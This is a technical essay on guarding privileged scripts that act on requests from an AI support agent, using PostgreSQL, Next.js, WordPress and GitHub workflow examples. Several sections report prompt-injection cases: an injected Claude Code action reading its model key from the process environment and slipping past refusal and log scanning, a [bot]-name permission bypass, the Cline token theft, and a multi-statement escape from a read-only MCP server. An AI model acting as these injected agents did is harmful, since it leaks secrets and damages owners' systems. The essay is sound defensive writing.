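Even if the agent can't call any privileged function, another role might unintentionally run the agent's code. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* warns that users who can define functions or triggers can cause this. A trigger is a function that the database runs automatically when a row changes. If `support_agent` owned `credit_requests`, the agent could attach a trigger to it, and the trigger's code would run under `billing_writer` the next time the script marked a request as done. *Function Security* describes tight control over who may create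 objects as the strongest protection, so a role other than `support_agent` should own the table.

### The race in setuid scripts

Unix administrators once had a similar problem with scripts that ran under their owner's identity. The processor can execute a compiled program directly, but a script is text that another program, the interpreter, has to read. When a user starts a script, the kernel starts the interpreter named in the script's first line and passes it the script's file name.

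On older systems that honoured the setuid bit on scripts, the interpreter received the owner's rights before it opened the script file. A user could start the script through a link, then point the link at another file before the interpreter opened it. *Re: SetUID scripts* (1996), a message on a mailing list for the Unix system NetBSD, notes that this let a user run arbitrary code as the superuser.

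The script's author could do nothing about this race. Even careful argument checks didn't help, because the interpreter never read them. *Dangers of SUID Shell Scripts*, in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, fixes one weakness after another in a script for changing passwords, then concedes that better programming can't remove the race. In *SUID permission on Bash script*, RW (2009) quotes another FreeBSD user who makes the same point but adds that the kernel and the interpreter can remove the race if they cooperate.

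On Solaris, a commercial Unix, the kernel opens the script and gives the interpreter a reference to the open file instead of a name, so changing the link afterwards has no effect. Linux avoids the problem by ignoring the setuid bit on scripts. A guarded script with that bit therefore runs on Linux with its caller's rights and can't reach the key, so it fails safely. For those who still need a script to run with its owner's rights, the Linux Documentation Project (TLDP) suggests a small compiled setuid program that sets up clean environment variables and calls the script by its full path, and adds that an attacker must not be able to change the script.

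A scheduler avoids the old race because the agent doesn't start the script or supply a link to it. But the scheduler still finds the script by name every minute, so if the agent's user can write to the script's folder, it can replace the file without needing to win a race. The file, its folder and every folder above it should belong to an account that the agent can't use.

### Server functions with a public address

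A developer may unintentionally make a privileged function on a website callable from outside. Next.js, a framework for building websites, lets developers write Server Actions, which are functions that run on the server but can be called from browser code as if they were local. The company might have an action called `issueCredit` behind a button on a staff page. To make the button work, Next.js gives the function an address on the web server. A program can call the function without opening the page by sending the right request to this address, and the support agent could send that request if it has a general tool for web requests.

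The security company QueryPie relayed a warning from the Next.js documentation that an action becomes a public endpoint as soon as a developer creates and exports it. Next.js has since narrowed this exposure by removing unused functions from the code it sends to browsers, so they have no public address, and by encrypting the identifiers of the others. It also compares the origin stated in a request with the server's own address and rejects the request if they don't match. This check helps against hostile pages in a staff member's browser but does little against an agent that writes its own requests, because the agent can state any origin.

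An action that a page uses keeps its address, as `issueCredit` would. Next.js' *Forms* therefore tells developers to verify inside every action who the user is and what that user may do. The company needs this check for its staff page anyway. For the agent's route, a stronger option is to keep the function that holds the billing key off the public website and run it on a server that doesn't accept connections from the agent's network.

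### The key in the build runner

In June 2026 Microsoft published a case in which one of an agent's tools bypassed a barrier that the agent's developers had built. Claude Code GitHub Action runs Anthropic's coding agent in a GitHub Actions runner, the machine that carries out a repository's automated jobs. The agent reads issues and comments, which anyone can write on a public repository. The runner also holds keys, including the one used to pay for the language model.

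Anthropic had anticipated the danger for the agent's shell tool. When people without write access to the repository could trigger the agent, its shell commands ran in a sandbox, with the keys removed from their environment. But the tool for reading files ran inside the agent's own process, whose environment still contained the model key. Linux makes a process's environment available as a file. In a lab test with the shell protection on, Microsoft's researchers placed an instruction in material the agent would read, and the agent opened that file and revealed the key.

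Two other defences failed in the same test. The model didn't refuse to print the key, because the request looked like a harmless compliance task. GitHub's scanner, which hides keys it recognises in logs and comments, missed this one because the model had altered it slightly before printing it. Both defences try to detect a secret only when it is being output, after the agent already has it.

Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic released a version in which the reading tool rejects the sensitive system files. This closes the route Microsoft found, but it is another list of forbidden files, and blocking a file doesn't remove the key from the process. Even a fairly serious search can miss flaws like this. An hour of automated testing from the outside by a frontier AI model found nothing, and the researchers found the gap only after giving the model the source code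 and directing its work.

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. The support agent has to read customers' tickets and send requests, so under this rule it must not have access to secrets. Microsoft also advises giving each workflow its own key, with only the permissions it needs, and setting alerts for unusual use of a key. These measures limit what a thief could do if a key still leaks. For stricter isolation, Microsoft points to the design of GitHub Agentic Workflows.

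### Requirement AR4

That design's specification turns the barrier into a formal requirement. Under AR4, "no privilege escalation path", GitHub forbids the agent's environment to gain access to the write job's credentials by any mechanism, and gives environment variables, leaked files and API endpoints as examples. In slightly shortened notation, the formal version is:

for every moment t from agent_start to agent_end: accessible_credentials(agent, t) ∩ (write credentials ∪ mention credentials) = ∅

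The mention credentials are used to look up the people and teams that a comment names. The formula requires that the agent, while running, cannot reach any credentials it must not have.

AR4 is broader than AR1, the rule on declared permissions, because it counts every credential the agent could obtain, whether or not anyone meant to provide it. The repository script with its key in `billing.toml` could pass AR1, since the agent's own job may have no declared permissions, but it would fail AR4 as soon as the agent started. Microsoft's case shows the same gap for the model key, since nothing in the runner's settings showed that one of the agent's tools could read it.

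The words "every moment" also rule out short exposures. If a set-up step writes a key to a file and deletes it a second after the agent starts, it breaks the requirement even if the agent never reads the file. GitHub meets this part mostly by starting the write job later, and on GitHub's own runners that job also gets a fresh machine. The subscription company can't rely on timing, because its support agent may run all day while the scheduler uses the password for `billing_writer` 1,440 times. The separation has to come entirely from where the two programs run.

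Some write jobs, such as one that issues credits, contact services outside GitHub. For these, AR4 lists further places where a credential must never appear, including prompts, tool descriptions, the file of requests, generated configuration files, logs and error messages. Logs and error messages are easy to overlook. If the company's script posts its outcome on the ticket and a database error includes the password, the agent will see it when it next reads the ticket. AR4 also forbids using one service's credential for another service or deriving one credential from another, so that a leaked chat token can't be used to access billing.

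GitHub specifies only a manual audit and code review for AR4. That is probably unavoidable, because nobody can list every way a process might come across a secret. The company could still automate part of the search by putting a dummy value wherever the script keeps its real password, running the agent on ordinary tickets, and looking for the value in the agent's files, environment and logs. It could also try to log in as `billing_writer` from the agent's machine. If the dummy value turns up or the login succeeds, the company has found a leak, but finding nothing doesn't rule out leaks in places it didn't search.

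AR4 applies only while the agent is running, and an agent can leave files behind, for instance in a shared cache, that affect a later job that holds the credentials. The requirement also doesn't stop the agent from inserting a request to send £40 to the wrong account, which the script will find in the table like any other request.

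## How the script checks who is calling

The guarded script needs to check who is calling even if the agent can't start it, because the scheduler is rarely the only thing that runs it. At the subscription company, staff may issue credits by hand, a web page may call the same code, and a developer may later add a route that the agent can reach. The script has to identify each caller, look up the caller's permissions, and refuse anyone without administrative rights.

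### Ranking the evidence

A script has only indirect evidence of who its caller is, such as a user number or a token. How far it can rely on that evidence depends on who supplied it. The usual kinds, from strongest to weakest, are these:

| Evidence | Who supplies it | How the wrong caller could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| User ID of the calling process | The kernel | By getting a program to run under the permitted user, for example through a loose sudo rule |
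| Role that logged in to the database | The database server, after checking a password or other proof | By using a stolen password |
| Signed token that expires | An issuer that the script trusts | By copying a valid token, or getting the issuer to make a new one |
| Network address | The network | By sending the request from a permitted machine, or through one |
| Name, header, flag or environment variable | The caller | By writing the expected value |

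Evidence of who is calling counts only if the caller can't write it. This rules out everything in the last row, including the `BILLING_ADMIN` variable that the repository script relied on. A script can still use such values for choices that don't affect security, such as the language of its messages.

The script checks the kernel's record of the caller's numeric user ID first because an ordinary process can't switch to another user's ID. Each process inherits its ID from the process that started it. When two programs communicate through a local socket, a connection within one machine, the receiver can ask the kernel for the sender's ID. This ID identifies the user but not the program, so if the agent runs under a developer's account, its requests carry the same ID as the developer's own.

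The kernel's record doesn't extend to other machines, so a database server usually requires a password from remote callers. How reliable its login record is depends on the server's settings. PostgreSQL's trust login method, for example, accepts whatever role name the client gives. The value `system_user` normally records how the user proved their identity, but after a trust login it is NULL (missing), according to PostgreSQL's *System Information Functions and Operators*. The role name is then only the caller's claim, and it is no more reliable than a header.

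A signed token can carry an identity between machines. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how GitHub Actions does this. GitHub can give a job a token that names the workflow and the repository it runs in, and an outside service verifies GitHub's signature before it grants access. The job can read the token but can't alter it without invalidating the signature. The service should also check that the token hasn't expired and that GitHub issued it for that service. Expiry limits how long a stolen token works, but it doesn't help if the thief has the credentials to request new ones.

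A network address is weaker still, because it identifies a machine, not the program or person using it. A caller may also be able to forge it. When a web server sits behind a proxy, every connection comes from the proxy's address, and the original address arrives in a header that the caller can write unless the proxy overwrites it.

For the £40 credit, the script checks two identities. The kernel's record should show that the script is running under the scheduler's user. The database's record, in the column that the agent can't fill in, should show that `support_agent` inserted the row.

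### `current_user` and `session_user` in PostgreSQL

Suppose the company wants staff to issue credits by hand without giving them any rights over the balances table. It could mark the function `apply_credit` as `SECURITY DEFINER`, so that it runs with the rights of its owner, `billing_writer`. The staff log in as `billing_staff`, and the scheduler still logs in as `billing_writer`. The developer wants the function to refuse everyone else, and could write the test in two ways:

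```sql
-- Wrong: in this function, current_user is the owner
IF current_user NOT IN ('billing_writer', 'billing_staff') THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'caller not allowed';
END IF;

-- Right: session_user is the role that logged in
IF session_user NOT IN ('billing_writer', 'billing_staff') THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'caller not allowed';
END IF;
```

`current_user` is the role whose rights currently apply. Inside a function that runs with its owner's rights, that role is the owner, here `billing_writer`. The wrong test therefore checks whether `billing_writer` is in a list that includes it, so the test passes for every caller. If the list had contained only `billing_staff`, the test would have refused everyone and the developer would have noticed the mistake at once.

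`session_user` normally remains the role that opened the connection, and only a superuser can change it. PostgreSQL's documentation compares `session_user` and `current_user` to a Unix process's real user (who started it) and effective user (whose rights it has). Apache Derby, another database, has the same pitfall. Apache's *SESSION_USER function* explains that in a routine that runs with its definer's rights, `CURRENT_USER` returns the owner of the routine's schema, while `SESSION_USER` still returns the user who created the session.

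The same mistake can be harder to see when the script checks group membership. If each member of staff has a personal login, the developer may prefer to test whether the caller belongs to the group `billing_staff`. PostgreSQL's `pg_has_role` function does this, taking a user, a role and a kind of membership. If the developer leaves out the user, PostgreSQL assumes `current_user` and checks whether the guarded function's owner belongs to the group. To check the caller, the developer has to pass `session_user` explicitly.

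PostgreSQL also checks the caller, and runs the function only if the caller has the right to execute it. The company should use both this check and the test inside the function, because each can catch something the other misses. Suppose a developer writes a second function, `fix_invoice`, which also runs with the rights of `billing_writer` and calls `apply_credit`. If the agent may execute `fix_invoice`, PostgreSQL allows the inner call because the effective user is then `billing_writer`. But `session_user` is still `support_agent`, so the test inside `apply_credit` rejects the call. In Hardy's terms, `fix_invoice` is a confused deputy, and the test stops the agent from using that function's authority to apply a credit.

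A login doesn't always correspond to one person, however. In *SYSTEM_USER reserved word implementation*, Drouvot pointed out to PostgreSQL's developers that the identity someone proves at login may differ from `session_user`, and that the connection then had no record of it. For example, an administrator can let several operating-system users log in under one database role. PostgreSQL has since added `system_user`, which records the proven identity. With the login method called peer, that identity is the operating-system user name, according to the change's description in Drouvot's *Introduce SYSTEM_USER*. The database can therefore pass on the strongest evidence in the table, as long as the caller is on the same machine.

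If a web page logs in to the database under one role for all its visitors, none of these values shows which visitor pressed the button. `session_user` and `system_user` identify only the page's login, so the page has to check its own users.

### What `is_admin()` tests in WordPress

In WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, the function `is_admin()` returns true if the request is for an administrative screen, whoever made it. WordPress' *is_admin()* warns that the function does not check whether the user is an administrator. A developer writing a plugin, an extension to WordPress, could easily assume that it does.

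If the company's staff page were a WordPress plugin, a wrong test and a right one might look like this:

```php
// Wrong: tests which screen the request is for
if ( ! is_admin() ) { wp_die( 'Not allowed' ); }

// Right: tests what the logged-in user may do
if ( ! current_user_can( 'issue_credits' ) ) { wp_die( 'Not allowed' ); }
```

The wrong test, `is_admin()`, breaks the rule about evidence because it depends on the address requested, which the caller chooses. WordPress pages, including public ones, often send background requests through a shared file in the administrative folder. That file marks every request as administrative, so `is_admin()` returns true even for requests from ordinary visitors. According to a note on the same page, it also returns false in the block editor, where people with editing rights do much of their work.

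The script should identify the user from the login that WordPress has verified, then check whether that user has a named capability, which the company would define itself. WordPress' *current_user_can()* documentation advises against testing for a role such as "administrator", because the results may be unreliable. For some capabilities, the developer can also pass an object's ID to check whether the user may edit a particular post, not just posts in general. A credit plugin could similarly limit each member of staff to certain accounts.

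Plugin Vulnerabilities (2019), a site that tracks flaws in WordPress plugins, argued that WordPress should replace `is_admin()` because the function's name had helped cause flaws that attackers exploited. A proposal on WordPress' own development site acknowledges that the names of this function and its relatives can be confusing, and suggests aliases ending in `_admin_screen`. A better name would probably prevent more mistakes than the warning in the documentation, since developers who think the meaning is obvious have no reason to look it up.

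### An internal header in Next.js

In March 2025 the makers of Next.js disclosed CVE-2025-29927, a flaw that let outsiders supply evidence the framework should have accepted only from its own code. Next.js lets developers write middleware, code that runs on each request before the framework chooses a page. Many developers put their login check there so that one piece of code covers every page.

Middleware may send a request to its own site, which would start the middleware again and could create an endless loop. *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025), by Vercel, the company behind Next.js, explains that the framework prevented this with an internal header. The header marked that the middleware had already run, so the routing process skipped it.

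Only Next.js was supposed to write the header, but anyone who sends a web request can add headers to it, and the server didn't check where this one came from. An outsider could therefore make the server skip the middleware, including any login check in it. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as improper authorisation in *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), with a severity of 9.1 out of 10.

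Next.js fixed this by validating the header and removing it if validation fails. For sites that couldn't update, Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025) recommended blocking outside requests with the header before they reached the server. Both measures return control of the header to the system that is supposed to write it. The same precaution suits any internal signal sent through the same channel as a caller's input.

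The flaw affected sites that ran on their owners' servers and relied on middleware alone. Sites that Vercel hosted were safe, but only because Vercel happened to run its routing as a separate system. Sites that checked the user again in the code that did the work were also safe. If the company had such a check inside `issueCredit`, the function behind the button on its staff page, the function would still have refused a caller who skipped the middleware. Vercel says it doesn't recommend middleware as the only protection.

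The repair took longer than necessary. The researchers Rachid Allam and Yassir Alam reported the flaw on 27 February, but their first message covered only old versions, so Vercel gave it low priority. The Next.js team didn't take it up until 14 March, then released the main patches within four days.

### Names ending in `[bot]` in Claude Code GitHub Action

The best-documented failure of a caller check for an AI agent was in Claude Code GitHub Action. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, found it in January 2026.

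The action has powerful permissions by default. It works through a GitHub App, an account for a program instead of a person. Anthropic's documentation lists read and write access to a repository's files, issues and pull requests among the permissions the action relies on, and RyotaK also lists discussions and workflow files. Because anyone can put a prompt injection in a public issue, Anthropic's main protection was a check that allowed only users with write access to the repository to start the agent.

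A function called `checkWritePermissions` enforced this. Its logic, rewritten here in Python and stripped of details, was:

```python
def check_write_permissions(actor):
    if actor.endswith("[bot]"):
        return True
    return permission_level(actor) in ("admin", "write")
```

The actor is the account that GitHub identifies as having triggered the job. If the account belonged to a person, the function looked up its permissions on the repository and required write or administrator access. If the account's name ended in `[bot]`, the function returned true without looking anything up.

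GitHub puts that ending on the names of apps, and the exception relied on the assumption that a repository's administrators had chosen to install the app. They have installed most apps that act on a repository, but any app, like any user, can open issues and pull requests on any public repository, even one where it isn't installed. Anyone can register an app, so a stranger's app installed only on the stranger's own repository passed a check that the stranger's own account would have failed.

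GitHub added the ending, and the caller couldn't have forged it, but anyone could obtain it. A caller check therefore needs evidence that the caller can't write and that only permitted callers can get. If the function had looked up the app's permissions the way it looks up a person's, it would probably have refused.

The flaw affected the action's agent mode but not its tag mode. In tag mode, Claude responds when someone mentions it in an issue or comment. In agent mode, it carries out a task that the developer wrote into the workflow, such as sorting new issues. Only tag mode also ran a function called `checkHumanActor`, which checks with GitHub whether the account belongs to a person. According to a comment in the code, this function is meant to prevent bots from triggering the agent in a loop, so tag mode may have been safe by luck, much as Vercel's own hosting was.

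An outsider's text that got past the check reached an agent that held secrets. RyotaK showed that the agent could then disclose its job's environment variables in a public issue, including the credentials for requesting GitHub's signed identity token. Anthropic's server accepts that token as proof of which workflow is calling and returns another token with write access to the repository. The server's own check worked as designed, because the signature was valid. But the credentials used to request the signed token had leaked, so the signature was no longer evidence that the workflow was calling.

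Several of Anthropic's own repositories used the action, including the one that contains its source code. An attacker who gained write access to that repository could have changed the code that other projects run. RyotaK writes that this would have compromised every repository using the action, which is probably a little too strong, since projects pinned to an exact earlier version would have kept the clean code. According to The Hacker News, he demonstrated the attack only in his own test repositories, and there is no public sign that anyone used it against a real target.

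RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January. In the repaired version, agent mode also calls `checkHumanActor` before it does anything else, so apps can't start the agent by default. People still have to pass the permission lookup. Work on related weaknesses he reported, including ways around the first repairs, continued until April. Version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid him $3,800, plus $1,000 for the later bypasses. The rating uses a newer version of the scoring system than the 9.1 for Next.js, so the two aren't directly comparable.

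Four days is a quick response, and the repair is sound because it refuses a whole class of callers by default. A repository that needs a bot to start the agent has to make an exception, and even an exception for one named bot can be weak. SonarSource, which makes tools for checking code, warns that the actor is whoever triggered the event, not necessarily whoever wrote the commit or pull request. GitHub's *GHSA-v5vr-h3xq-8v6w* describes an earlier case, in an action that automatically merged pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating software libraries. The action checked only that the actor was Dependabot, so another program with enough permissions could have added its own commit to Dependabot's pull request and had it merged too. The action didn't check Dependabot's cryptographic signature on each commit, which would have been better evidence. The workflow scanner zizmor now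 flags conditions that rely on a bot's name.

### Trusted callers, untrusted text

RyotaK also found workflows in which the developer had switched off the caller check. The action has a setting, `allowed_non_write_users`, that lets listed users start the agent even if they lack write access, and an asterisk allows everyone. Anthropic warned in its documentation that the setting was a significant risk and advised using it only with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. But Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues used the asterisk, and developers copied it into many repositories.

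The setting meets a real need, since an agent that sorts public issues has to read what strangers write. But the permission Anthropic suggested as safe, writing to issues, also lets a job edit any issue, including a trusted user's. An attacker who obtained that permission could wait for a trusted user's issue to start a second workflow, then edit the issue before the agent read it. The caller check would approve the trusted user, but the agent would read the attacker's text. Anthropic now makes the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger, although Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* reports a later flaw in how the action matched its checks to events.

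In February 2026, attackers exploited a similar configuration in the issue-sorting workflow of Cline, another coding agent, to steal a token for publishing its software. They then released an unauthorised version, which remained available for about eight hours. The Hacker News reports that it installed a separate, harmless agent, but the same access would have let them distribute malware.

A caller check identifies who started the job, but someone else may have written the text the job acts on. The £40 credit has the same gap, because the agent bases its request on a customer's ticket.

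### Tests for a guard

A guard should refuse by default, which means the script lists the callers it accepts and refuses all others, with no early exit that returns true for a special case. The exception for bots was such an exit, and it applied to apps that nobody had thought about when they wrote it. To test this, the company can create a new database role with no rights and have it call `apply_credit`. The call should fail even though no rule mentions the role.

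It should also fail closed, so that a missing answer counts as a refusal. This is easy to get wrong in SQL, where a comparison with NULL gives NULL, neither true nor false, and an `IF` treats NULL as if it were false. Suppose the company runs the scheduler on the database's own machine, under an operating-system user called `billing`, and has the function test for that:

```sql
-- Wrong: if system_user is NULL, this doesn't refuse
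IF system_user <> 'peer:billing' THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'caller not allowed';
END IF;

-- Right: NULL counts as different, so this refuses
IF system_user IS DISTINCT FROM 'peer:billing' THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'caller not allowed';
END IF;
```

If an administrator later switches the server to trust logins, `system_user` becomes NULL and the wrong version lets everyone through. `inet_client_addr`, which reports a caller's network address, can cause the same error because it returns NULL for connections through a local socket. A helper function marked `STRICT` can also cause it, because PostgreSQL returns NULL without running the function if any argument is NULL. The company should test these cases by connecting through a local socket and by making each lookup fail in turn. If the service that stores staff permissions is down, the script should refuse to issue credits.

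The check has to cover every route to the change. Agent mode lacked a check that tag mode had, and requests that skipped the middleware on the Next.js sites also skipped the only check. The most reliable place for the check is in the code that makes the change, because every route runs that code. The company can then list its routes, such as the scheduled script, the staff page and any function that calls `apply_credit`, and try each one with a caller who should be refused.

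The check has to be tested with a real, unprivileged caller. In WordPress, `current_user_can()` returns true for a super admin, the highest level of user, unless a rule specifically denies the capability, so a developer who tests the staff page from such an account will learn little about what other users can do. On a PostgreSQL mailing list, someone complained that both `current_user` and `session_user` returned the function's owner. Albe, in *Invoking user of the function with SECURITY DEFINER*, replied with an example in which one user created a function and another called it, and `session_user` correctly returned the caller. The person asking may have been logged in as the owner, which would have made the two values identical.

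Testing the script by imitating the agent from an administrator's session can also mislead. PostgreSQL's command `SET ROLE support_agent` changes `current_user` but leaves `session_user` as the administrator. A script that correctly checks `session_user` would then be checking the administrator, and one that wrongly checks `current_user` would still be checking the function's owner. The company should test by logging in as `support_agent`, with the agent's own password and from the agent's machine.

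The company should also confirm that `billing_staff` can still issue a credit, since a broken guard that refuses everyone would pass all the other tests. When a trial call fails, the log should show that the caller check refused it, because a call that fails for another reason, such as a mistyped account number, doesn't test the guard.

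## How the script checks what is being asked

Even a perfect caller check can't stop a bad request. When the scheduler starts the guarded script, the script still acts on a row that the agent wrote. If the agent followed an instruction hidden in a customer's ticket, the script could use the rights of `billing_writer` to do what that customer wants, making it a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The request check has to prevent this, or at least limit the damage.

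For the £40 credit, the script first checks that it supports the operation and that the fields are correctly formatted. It then identifies the account, compares the request with the company's records, applies the limits and cleans any free text. GitHub also fixes the order of checks in the write job of its Agentic Workflows. A request that fails any check must never reach the call that makes the change.

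### Operations and fields

The script should have a list of allowed operations and refuse everything else. The subscription company's list has one entry, `request_credit`. If a developer later gives `billing_writer` the right to cancel subscriptions, the agent still can't cancel them until someone adds cancellation to the list.

GitHub offers more than 50 built-in operations, and the developer enables the ones a workflow needs. Even a short list of enabled operations can give the agent broad authority. For example, `dispatch-workflow` lets the agent start other workflows with inputs it chooses, which gives it authority over whatever those workflows do with its inputs.

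Each operation also needs declared fields with declared types. GitHub builds the request it passes on from these fields alone, so it leaves out anything extra the agent writes. The write job may drop an invalid optional field and continue, but it must not use such a field to authorise a request or choose its target.

Declaring a type isn't enough for an amount of money. The amount in the credit request arrives as text, and a developer could test it in two ways:

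```python
# Wrong: "nan" and "-40" both pass
amount = float(text)
if amount > 50:
    stop()

# Right: check the format, then both ends of the range
if not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]{1,4}\.[0-9]{2}", text):
    stop()
amount = Decimal(text)
if not 0 < amount <= 50:
    stop()   # a person decides on larger credits
```

In the wrong version, `nan` becomes a special value meaning "not a number". Every size comparison with it is false, so the check for amounts above 50 doesn't reject it. The text `-40` also passes, and a negative credit would charge the customer. The right version describes an acceptable amount, so the developer doesn't have to think of every bad one.

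### Who chooses the target

The most dangerous field is usually the one that names what to change. GitHub lets the developer decide who fills it in. For an operation such as adding a comment, the `target` setting has three possible values:

| Setting | Where the write job gets the item's number | Equivalent for the credit |
|---|---|---|
| `triggering` (the default) | The event that started the workflow | The account behind the ticket that started the agent |
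| A fixed number | The developer's configuration | One account, such as a test account |
| `*` | The agent's request | Any account the agent names |

Under the first two settings, the write job ignores any number the agent supplies. GitHub says this check must happen when the write job runs, and that neither the prompt nor the tool's schema may replace it. So if a developer tells the agent to comment only on the current issue but sets the target to `*`, nothing stops the agent from commenting on another.

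Ignoring the agent's number works well for comments, since the worst outcome is a comment in the wrong place. With payments, ignoring it could send money to the wrong customer, so the company's script should still compare the account number with the ticket.

Requests can also target other repositories, but GitHub requires an exact list of these, without wildcards. A list for one operation replaces the general list instead of narrowing it. In GitHub's example, issues may go to a repository that isn't on the general list, so an auditor who reads only that list would miss it. The specification also contradicts itself about what happens if nobody writes a list. Its security rules require the write job to refuse all other repositories, but its description of the setting treats an empty list as no restriction. A developer should write the list out and test a request to a repository that isn't on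 it.

The subscription company doesn't yet have the equivalent of `triggering`. Its script can look up the account behind ticket 9917, but the agent supplies the ticket number and every run logs in under the same role, so an agent working on ticket 9917 could cite ticket 9920. To prevent this, the company could start a separate run for each ticket and send each run's requests through a small relay outside the agent's environment. The relay would fill in the number of the ticket that started the run.

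### Facts from the company's records

The script should use the company's own records to establish any fact that would justify the credit, including who owns ticket 9917 and whether there was a duplicate charge.

GitHub applies the same caution to a value from one of its own trusted jobs. A developer can have a workflow create an issue where people guide the agent while it runs. If the run fails, a later job turns this issue into the failure report. Before writing, the job must check that the issue number it received belongs to an open issue in the workflow's own repository and not to a pull request. If the check fails, the job must not pick another issue. GitHub requires this because a malformed value could otherwise make the job update an arbitrary issue.

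A lookup is only as reliable as the record it reads. If the agent can edit the ticket's account field, the script may be checking the agent's request against a value the agent entered. Email tickets have a similar weakness, because a sender can forge an address and the help desk may then file the message under someone else's account. The help desk should set the account field from the customer's login.

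Where the records are good enough, the script can work out the amount too. If they show that the company charged account 4182 twice for £40, the script can credit exactly £40, whatever amount the agent requested. The company has to rely on limits for goodwill credits, such as an apology for an outage, because no record shows what it owes.

### The £1,000 bound

The limit of £1,000 a day on credits that no person has approved (20 × £50) holds however badly the agent behaves, because nothing in the calculation depends on the agent. It does depend on how the script counts. The script has to keep the number of credits issued in a table that the agent can't change, and it has to test and raise that number in one step:

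```sql
-- Wrong: two runs can both read 19 and both continue
SELECT issued FROM credit_days WHERE day = current_date;
UPDATE credit_days SET issued = issued + 1
WHERE day = current_date;

-- Right: one statement tests the limit and takes a place
UPDATE credit_days SET issued = issued + 1
WHERE day = current_date AND issued < 20;
```

Two runs can overlap if one takes longer than a minute, or if a member of staff issues a credit by hand at the same moment. In the correct version, PostgreSQL makes the second update wait for the first and then tests the condition again on the new value. If the statement changes no row, the script stops. It also stops if nobody created a row for the day, so the check fails closed. The script should write the credit in the same transaction, so that if the credit fails, the update is undone too.

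The bound applies to a calendar day, so 20 credits just before midnight and 20 just after would cost £2,000 within minutes. The company can prevent this by counting credits over the previous 24 hours instead. Because the bound is per day rather than per incident, the loss could reach £3,000 or more if an attack starts on Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday.

GitHub's maximum counts apply within a single run, so they don't give a bound of this kind. Several, including those for comments and new issues, default to one, but an attacker who can start more runs gets more operations. If the company adopted GitHub's rule, with one credit per run and one run per ticket, 500 hostile tickets could cost it £25,000. GitHub also limits each type of operation separately, with no combined limit. Under that rule, if the company later let the agent extend subscriptions as well as issue credits, the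 £1,000 limit would cover only the credits.

When an agent exceeds one of GitHub's limits, the write job rejects all the operations of that type. With a limit of three, an agent that requests four issues gets none. GitHub does this because carrying out only some of the operations could leave things in an inconsistent state. This suits a set of related issues, but it would be a bad rule for credits to different customers, because one manipulated ticket could push the total over the limit and block everyone's credits. The company's script should accept credits in order of arrival until it reaches 20 and hold the rest for a person.

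Matching tickets to accounts further limits what one attacker can take. Without it, one hostile ticket could send all 20 credits to the same account, earning the attacker £1,000 a day. If each ticket can lead to only one credit, and that credit must go to the account that opened the ticket, a hostile ticket can earn at most £50. The attacker could still write 20 tickets, but if the company also limits each account to one credit a month, taking £1,000 in a day requires 20 accounts, each with its own ticket. The company's maximum daily loss is still £1,000, but a single dishonest customer can take only £50 a month and can no longer use up the day's credits and make everyone else wait.

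The same match limits honest mistakes, since an agent that misreads a ticket can only overpay the customer who wrote it.

### Cleaning free text

The `reason` field is harder to check because the agent can write anything in it. The script should never base a decision on it, but people and programs will read it later. A web page might treat part of it as code, a line break in it might create a fake log entry, and another agent might follow it as an instruction.

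GitHub cleans every text field before it publishes anything. The write job first puts the characters into a standard form and removes invisible ones, which could hide a forbidden link from the later steps. It removes links that aren't web or email addresses and, if the developer has listed permitted domains, links to any other domain. It neutralizes any command at the start of the text that might trigger another bot, along with mentions of people the developer hasn't allowed. Finally, it removes hidden comments and shortens very long text.

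The company can avoid much of this by replacing `reason` with a choice from a fixed list, such as "duplicate charge" or "outage". A support reply or a bug report can't be reduced to a list, and cleaning its text can remove harmful formatting but not harmful meaning. GitHub concedes that an agent can stay within all the configured limits and still produce content that looks legitimate but doesn't belong where it appears. It recommends monitoring and periodic review, which find such content only after publication.

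### What a detection model adds

Because GitHub's detection job uses a language model, it can judge meaning to some extent. The model can detect that a reply has nothing to do with the question or that a code change does more than described. In the credit example, it could read ticket 9917 and report problems that rules about fields and amounts would miss, such as the customer never mentioning a duplicate charge, or part of the message seeming to address the agent.

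The detection model can be wrong, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 95% of hostile requests and that its errors are independent. An attacker who sends 20 tickets then has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of getting at least one past it. A real attacker would probably do better by learning from the failures and writing text aimed at the detection model itself. The £50 ceiling on credits doesn't have this weakness, because the wording of a ticket can't change whether £500 is over the limit.

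The company can still use such a model if the model is only allowed to make the outcome stricter. The model could refuse a request that the rules accept, or send it to a person, but it shouldn't be able to raise a limit or approve something the rules refuse. If the model then misses a hostile ticket, the company loses £50. If the model were the only check, the company could lose whatever `billing_writer` can reach.

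### A read-only server that could write

Typed requests are restrictive, and developers often prefer a general tool that accepts any query. A script that offers such a tool has to work out from the query's text which operation is being requested, on which account and for how much, all of which a typed request would state explicitly. Even the simplest version of this task, telling reads from writes, is hard, as a well-studied failure shows.

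Anthropic published a reference server that connected agents to PostgreSQL through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent could send it any query, but the server was supposed to allow only reads. It ran each query inside a read-only transaction, then rolled the transaction back. PostgreSQL rejects changes to data while such a transaction is open.

The server was designed for one statement per call, but its database library accepted several in one string, as Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains. A query could therefore end the read-only transaction itself, and the database ran the rest with the full rights of the server's login. Datadog deleted every table this way in its demonstration. The caller check could not prevent this, because the request came from the agent the server was meant to serve.

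Datadog's fix sends each query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single statement, and discards the database connection after every call. Datadog Security Labs also recommends that the server log in under a restricted role, which stops unauthorised changes to data. Discarding the connection matters even with such a role, because the server reused connections and one caller could change a setting that affected the next. Datadog showed that a caller could set a time limit of one millisecond and make other people's queries fail until the connection expired.

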